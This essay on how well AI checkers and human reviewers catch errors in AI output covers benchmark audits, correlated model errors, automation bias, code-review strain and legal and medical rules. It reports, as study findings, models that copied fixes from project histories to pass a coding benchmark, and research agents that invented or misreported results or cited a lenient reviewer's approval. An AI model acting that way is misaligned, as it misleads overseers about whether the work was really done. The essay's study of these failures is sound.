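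According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 had trouble solving.

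OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

An overly strict test rejects good work, but a lax test is worse for anyone who wants to do without a human reader, because it can let an incomplete fix pass. The SWE-bench Pro audit suggests that AI systems are less likely than people to notice lax tests. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's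 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. Neither figure includes lax tests among the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

A model can also pass a good test without solving the problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

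These error rates may not apply to a company's own tests. The benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote for one fix, whereas a company can write tests for the behaviour it wants. But the audits show that a test suite can still have many faults after experts have carefully screened it.

### Research that runs but doesn't answer the question

Empirical research is harder to check because its quality depends mostly on choices that no test covers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that weren't yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and rented processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review submissions to a leading conference.

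The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Many ordinary checks wouldn't have caught what was wrong. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported something, all of which the coordinating agent, told to double-check, had already caught. The worst problems were in the reasoning. One agent had to design a detector that warns when the data reaching a model have changed in character. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal from inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Someone who reran the experiments could have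 confirmed the numbers without noticing that leap.

AI reviewers raised the same objection. The agent's own reviewing model commented that negative results for six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the general claim, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But its comments mixed the fatal flaws with many minor ones, and the agents mostly added caveats when they should have started again. A more lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports.

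The AI reviewers found many of the right problems but were poor at showing which mattered most. It is also unclear whether they can recognize good work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Some of the researchers were also known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. Repeating one test with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

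### When a second model checks the first

When no exact test exists, people can ask a second AI model to check a result after the first check. This helps less if the second model tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports and 50 of them are wrong. A checker that misses 20% of the wrong reports leaves 10 undetected. If a second, independent checker also misses 20%, 2 remain. If the second checker instead misses 70% of what the first one missed, 7 remain.

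Testing the two checkers separately might not reveal how many errors both miss. The second checker could miss 7 of the 10 errors that the first missed, but only 3 of the 40 that the first caught. It would then miss 10 of the 50 errors overall, or 20%, the same rate as the first. To find out how much the second checker adds, people have to test it on the errors the first one missed.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured this using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material, and a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4, from a different company, found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the 94 errors that Claude had missed, or 69%, compared with 57% of all the errors. So the 70% in the invented example is realistic, but the assumption that the first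 checker misses only 20% may be optimistic.

Claude and GPT-5.4 together still found more errors than two Claude sessions did, 85 compared with 64. But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, because the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 sessions did. The reviews also produced many false alarms. Fewer than a third of the problems they listed matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real. The evidence is fairly weak because the mixed pair was among the best of several possible pairings, and nobody checked the software's matches between the reviewers' comments and the planted errors.

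Larger studies also find that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors lead AI judges to overrate weaker models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model.

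Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the problems that every model got wrong. There were 17 among 330 maths problems (5.2%) given to 67 models from 21 providers, and 5 among 63 hard programming problems given to 18 models. If errors had been independent, the 67 models would almost never have all failed the same maths problem, even if each had been wrong half the time. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have solved the problems that every model got wrong.

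Multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together. Chen took 79 science questions on which at least one model had always picked the right option, and asked the same questions again without the options. This time, 10 of the questions got no right answer from any model. A panel of AI models graded these answers, so some of those 10 results could be grading mistakes.

Models may also seem to share a mistake when the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked into this for rough numerical estimates. About 5.5% of the questions had suspicious answers, but removing them changed the errors very little. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, where 0 would mean they were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. If *n* equally accurate answers have errors with correlation *r*, their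 average is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. Thirty answers from different models are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of extra models would raise this above 1/0.591, or about 1.7. Those were small models, but larger ones have a similar problem with forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

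A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but someone who didn't already know the law couldn't have told which model was right.

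The size of the overlap is uncertain. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found that the correlation between their results was 0.43 under one grading method and 0.21 under another. Combining models can still help a good deal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, the gain was less than half of what independent errors would have produced. A second model is often worth using, but multiplying the two models' miss rates would underestimate how often both miss, because their errors aren't independent.

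It is hard to measure how accurate an AI checker is. *Pramana* (2026) argues that this requires correct answers, and that producing them takes people back to the problem they wanted the checker to solve. Planting errors, as Song did, partly avoids this, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones AI systems make on their own.

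### Leaving people the goals and definitions

People can also choose the questions and leave the rest to machines. One experiment of this kind is Tau Ceti, a library of formal mathematics that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative are helping to set up. People write the "roadmaps" that direct the work, along with the rules for reviewing it. AI systems write the Lean code and review each other's contributions, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

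The project's description calls AI-formalized definitions "a priori, untrustworthy", and the kernel can't vet them. Under the review rules, AI reviewers must search for mistranslated ideas and for statements that are true only because they are empty. Continuing to prove theorems that use the definitions can also expose errors. If an AI system defined "prime number" so that 1 counted as prime, nobody could prove that every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, because 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. A bad definition that no later theorem used could go unnoticed for much longer.

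In this arrangement, AI systems still translate people's goals into formal definitions, because the roadmaps are mostly in ordinary prose. The AI reviewers may misread a roadmap in the same way as the AI that wrote the code. In *Clawristotle*, a smaller project, a person chooses the theorem, fixes the definitions and audits the final statement, while AI agents search for the proofs. That seems safer for a single theorem, but it would take far more human time for a whole library. Neither arrangement gives anyone an understanding of the proofs, which Tau Ceti explicitly leaves to human-curated libraries such as Mathlib.

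Dividing the work like this is most useful when the statement of the goal is much shorter than the result, as it was for the Riemann Hypothesis. Ordinary software often has no complete statement of its goal. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can check code only against itself, not against what people wanted. Empirical reports are even harder to divide this way, because a decision anywhere in the analysis can change which question the report answers.

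Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether a new procedure has shortened waits in its emergency department. The system reports that the average wait fell from three hours to two. The data are accurate, the code passes its tests, and a second model confirms the calculation. But the hospital wanted to know about everyone who came, and the analysis includes only patients who saw a doctor. It leaves out the people who gave up and went home, and there are now more of them.

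A nurse who read the analysis might notice this immediately, and so might another AI model, just as the AI reviewers noticed some of the flaws in the Kirgis study. But the nurse has seen people leave the waiting room and knows why the hospital asked, and perhaps nobody has written down either of these things for a model to use. Once she has pointed out the problem, the hospital can add an automatic check for patients who leave.

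## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A "human in the loop" is a person who must review or approve an output before it takes effect. A nurse who has seen patients give up and leave could find a mistake in a hospital's waiting-time report. A manager who signs the same report on the way to a meeting also counts as a human in the loop, and the hospital's records might look identical in both cases. Requiring approval ensures that somebody signs every report, but the only way to find out whether review improves the reports is to compare results with and without the reviewer.

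### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together did the same task. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

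In the analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better, the combination beat both of them by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, and two of them show the pattern:

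| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Involving people lowered accuracy on the hotel reviews by four points, so they must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human reviewers are least useful on the tasks people are worst at, which are the ones they have most reason to hand over.

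Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though the second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so this analysis is also a machine-generated result that people have mostly not read.

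The comparison in both studies is slightly unfair to the combination because it is measured against whichever of the two scored higher. Nobody knows for certain which is better until the experiment is over, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. An average score also barely reflects rare but serious mistakes, which reviewers are often there to catch.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

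Some experiments test what people do when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

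This is a very large effect, but it compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI advice. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than having no advice.

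A 2025 study suggests that experience can protect people from AI errors better than the mammography experiment implied. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the least experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for the most experienced. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so a small effect on the most experienced readers may have gone undetected.

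Language models mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. Since only half of their recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

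Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through similar cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently didn't make full use of its advice.

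Less experienced doctors seem to benefit most from a language model's suggestions and to be most at risk from its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the suggestions helped less experienced doctors considerably but didn't help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. A hospital's junior doctors could therefore improve on average while becoming less able to notice when the model is wrong.

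### When the code doubled and the reviewers didn't

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. Software companies keep records of real reviews, because developers propose code changes in "pull requests", which colleagues can comment on and approve.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

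The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and still approved about half without a comment. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people commented on roughly two-thirds more of them than before, but about four times as many went through without a human reviewer's comment.

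A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reviewer may have had nothing to add. He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in the quality of the company's code. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or human review hadn't been preventing many such problems. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

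*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with signs of it. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it. The study counted any formal review by someone other than the code's author, so an approval counted even if the reviewer had not checked the code.

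In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), surveyed developers reported tiredness and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviews didn't find it any easier to keep up. The paper also mentions a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of the code.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. At those rates, someone who checked 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 tools in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. If the tools were errors in an AI system's output, fewer errors would go unnoticed with the more accurate system, but its reviewer would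 check 1,000 items to catch seven errors and would be more likely to miss each one.

Experiments can easily hide this problem. In the mammography study, 12 of the 50 suggestions (24%) were wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer in ordinary screening.

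A reviewer who expects few errors may also stop checking for them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers, apparently AI models playing the part, checked drafts for wrong figures. When told, correctly, that 30% of the drafts were faulty, they looked something up in all 40 reviews. When told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so the failures came from a lack of effort rather than ability. People may behave differently, but this fits what overworked reviewers say about themselves.

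Seeing the machine's answer first can also change how a person thinks about the case, which psychologists call anchoring. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending gave that risk more weight relative to the other factors a judge should consider. Somebody in this position may feel that she made up her own mind, even though the score influenced which facts seemed important to her.

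Fluent writing may make errors harder to notice, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, a claim with better support. This is a problem for long machine-written reports, since few readers will trace every claim to its source.

Some reviewers couldn't find the error even with plenty of effort. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions made clear. Without intervention, the agent tended to invent a substitute from other columns and then "predict" it from the same columns. This is like defining leavers as people who attend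 few meetings, then using meeting attendance to predict who will leave. The predictions would match that definition almost perfectly, but they wouldn't show whether the model could predict who actually leaves.

Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work. Participants with more data science expertise questioned the agent's assumptions more often but tended to finish less of the task. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident, although their work wasn't rated any higher. With only 20 participants, the study is most useful for showing how a review can fail. A person who doesn't know that this kind of circularity exists will read the notebook, see an accuracy above 90% and approve it.

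### Changes that make review better

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have people write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with two other ways of making people think first, one of which was to make them wait for the AI's suggestion. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but they didn't eliminate it, and people disliked the designs that worked best.

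Judging first can also make reviewers less likely to accept the AI's correct answers. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often afterwards, whether or not it was right. Judging first makes sense for tasks where people are better than the AI, as with the bird photographs, but where the AI is much better, it could lead reviewers to reject good advice.

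Reviewers can also be told where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again half of the advice contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two additions. The traffic light might also work less well on errors ChatGPT makes on its own, because the other models could make the same mistakes and the light would then show green.

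Planting known errors among the real items makes errors less rare. Airport security systems do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets were more willing to report one after short bursts of searching with many targets and feedback on each answer. This should reduce misses but increase false alarms.

An organization can also plant errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them. If a hospital plants 50 known mistakes in a month of reports and its doctors catch 20, their detection rate is roughly 40%, which counting signatures would not reveal. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems in drug development, recommends testing human review like any other safety control. *Counting the Bandages* warns that the measured rate may be too high, since planted errors can be easier to find than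 natural ones.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable, but his study tested none of these.

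Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than any change to the final check. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments in which they handled different parts of a task had better results, even when compared with the better of the two working alone. This is only a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. The work in the hospital example could be divided like this, with a nurse deciding which patients to count and the software doing the arithmetic.

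### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued that requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that a person be able to overrule it, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight they call for, and that most of the available evidence suggests people can't. American judges, for example, often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

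Green draws two further conclusions from this. One is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, despite worries about errors and due process. The court relied on judges' discretion and said that the scores could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that only confirms what a judge would have done, and that scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

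He also argues that the rules shift blame onto people with little power. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said the investigation had failed, not the software. A detective and a commanding officer were disciplined, even though the officers hadn't chosen to buy the system and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

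In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing because the phrase makes a system sound safe without specifying what the human does.

Green's claim about what people can do is too sweeping. In the bird experiment, people corrected the AI very well, and the most experienced readers in the aneurysm study weren't noticeably misled. An official with an algorithm may also decide better than the same official without one, even if she is poor at overruling it. But this doesn't justify a policy that assumes human review will work. Green proposes that an agency should have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight is effective, and then get public approval before using it. The written showing seems hard to object to, since a trial with planted errors needn't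 be expensive. Public approval would be slow, and probably makes sense only for decisions as serious as sentencing or welfare.

### What a named person can still do

The best reply to Green is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes preventing harm from authorizing an action. Somebody who never improves a decision can still answer for it and hear complaints from the person it affects. Nobody has found a way to punish an algorithm, but Iyad Rahwan argues in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) that a human in the loop assures people that somebody will bear the consequences of a mistake and so has a reason to avoid it.

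Some evidence suggests that this incentive works. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability might therefore also help reviewers detect errors, at least when they have enough time to check more carefully.

The Detroit case shows that the person named on a form may be the wrong one to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter condition, that people should be able to trace a system's behaviour to somebody who understood it and could influence it. A developer who has twice as many pull requests to review as last year meets this condition poorly for code she approved without comment. The manager who set each reviewer's workload may meet it better. If so, the reply supports naming a responsible person, but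 often someone more senior than the person who clicks "approve".

Appeals are a stronger part of the reply, because they avoid several of the problems that defeat routine reviewers. Suppose a welfare office makes 1,000 decisions with AI and 10 are wrong. If five people who were wrongly refused appeal, along with 20 who were correctly refused, a fifth of the cases the official sees are mistakes, compared with one in a hundred for a routine reviewer. The official can also spend far longer on each case, and the applicant can supply facts missing from the file. The other five mistakes stand, though, and an appeal is no help to a patient who doesn't know that a risk score affected her treatment.

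## What four professions now require of a human

Green wants government agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Most professional rules require less. They make someone responsible for the output and often let that person decide how much of it to read. Medicine is the main exception, because regulators have approved software whose reports no clinician has to read.

### Law

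Lawyers were already responsible for work that trainees had drafted, and courts and bar associations have mostly extended that duty to AI. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers to check the legal analysis and citations in AI output, and correct any errors, before submitting it to a court. It also said lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do.

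For work that doesn't go to court, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The association gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. If she has tested the tool on a smaller set she read herself and found its summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. She can then rely on summaries nobody has compared with the originals, which is roughly what a reliabilist would recommend. The opinion is only advice, but state bars build on it. The Alabama State Bar, in *Artificial intelligence use best practices under existing professional conduct rules*, agrees that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work and adds that AI creates no new ethical duties.

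The leading English judgment is the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases of actual or suspected AI use. The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty. In one of the two cases, a solicitor relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist.

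The judges also expect heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure their colleagues comply, and they warned that the court would check this in future hearings. A public reprimand will rarely be enough for a lawyer who files false citations. The court will probably refer her to her regulator, and it can refer the most serious cases to the police.

In the other case, a barrister's argument about housing cited a decision called *El Gendi*, which doesn't exist. Its reference number belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates, so anyone who looked it up would have noticed the problem. The same document claimed that a section of the Housing Act "requires" councils to house people while they wait for a review, but the word in the Act is "may". Software that checks whether cited cases exist would have caught *El Gendi*, but a person or a capable AI model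 would have had to compare the claim with the section to catch the misreading.

Misreadings of real sources are fairly common. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a commercial firm, analyzed 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases and 20% were false quotations, both of which can be checked with software. Another 26% were real cases that were misdescribed in the filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one American state has changed its court rules to require verification that the legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could satisfy a narrow reading of that phrase without noticing that a case doesn't support her argument.

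The number of new cases recorded each quarter has begun to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had logged 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. He counted 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though some recent decisions may not have reached him yet.

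Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, the decline isn't good evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully. His database also includes only errors that a court noticed, and an invented case is easier to notice than a misdescribed one. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases by 28 October, so the warnings of 2025 didn't end the problem in the UK.

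Professional rules don't apply to most of the people responsible. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of Charlotin's cases involve people representing themselves, who have no professional regulator and often can't afford a lawyer. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, originally left these people out of its review of AI in court documents. But its final report of 29 October 2026 called for urgent guidance for them, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026).

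Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI For Preparing Court Documents* (2026) sets out the council's main proposals, which vary with how the court uses each document. A named legal professional should take responsibility for each written argument, without having to declare whether AI helped to write it. A professional human translator should certify every translation. Expert witnesses should declare any AI use that affected the substance of their reports, so that the other side can test their methods. Ordinary witnesses should declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements.

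The stricter rule for ordinary witnesses makes sense because a judge can assess an argument on its merits, whoever drafted it, but needs a witness's own account of what happened. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the hypothetical example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn her notes about a failed software project into a polished statement. The assistant might strengthen a claim about what caused the failure, and she might accept the stronger version even after reading it carefully, so reading is not a sufficient safeguard here. These proposals aren't yet in force.

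Judges are also held responsible for what they sign. In October 2026 an American appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case after one of his orders cited a decision that didn't exist and included invented passages of the law in dispute. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used an AI tool, and that the judge's court called the errors "clerical". The appeals court wasn't persuaded, and it also cancelled the injunction he had granted.

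### Medicine

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. According to Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, the agency called it the first authorized AI system to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

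The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* (2018) limits the software to adults with diabetes who have no existing diagnosis of retinopathy. It works with one named camera, a doctor must order its use, and patients shouldn't rely on it to find any other disease. The maker must also provide training in taking good images, one of the special controls listed in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. The operator therefore has to know how to photograph an eye, but not how to interpret the photograph.

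Instead of a reader, the FDA relied on a trial of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The software detected 87.4% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others, according to CLP's *FDA clears AI based device detect diabetes related eye problems*. If a clinic screened 1,000 people and 200 of them had more than mild retinopathy, software with those rates would find about 175 of them, miss 25, and refer about 84 of the others.

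An eye specialist examines everyone the software refers and can correct those 84 mistakes. But nobody has to read the images of the 741 people it cleared, who include all 25 missed cases. Some of those 25 may get a correct result at their next screening. A clinic can use the trial to estimate how many cases the software will miss, which is more than most hospitals know about their human reviewers, but it can't use the trial to identify those patients.

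ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, does something similar with chest X-rays. It looks for 75 abnormalities, and if it finds none, it writes the final report itself. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* confirms that no human doctor is involved in these reports. All other images go to a radiologist. In March 2022, the system received a CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*.

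Some people doubted the approval because Oxipit had published the wrong certificate. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* confirms the approval, since its author has seen the correct declaration. It also points out that hospitals already use other autonomous devices, such as pumps that adjust a patient's dose.

Some of ChestLink's safeguards apply to the clinic. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit runs a clinic's own X-rays through the system before deploying it there. Sectra's sales listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, recommends the system for adult patients at sites that already use a semi-autonomous version. This is a vendor's advice and may not be a legal requirement.

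It is less clear who is responsible for a report that no doctor has read. The EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. It doesn't specify whether a practitioner can meet this responsibility by relying on certified software, and countries may decide differently. In the United States, the American Medical Association has a policy, which isn't law, that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance. This seems fair, since a family doctor who orders an eye test from a machine can't check the result.

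### Software

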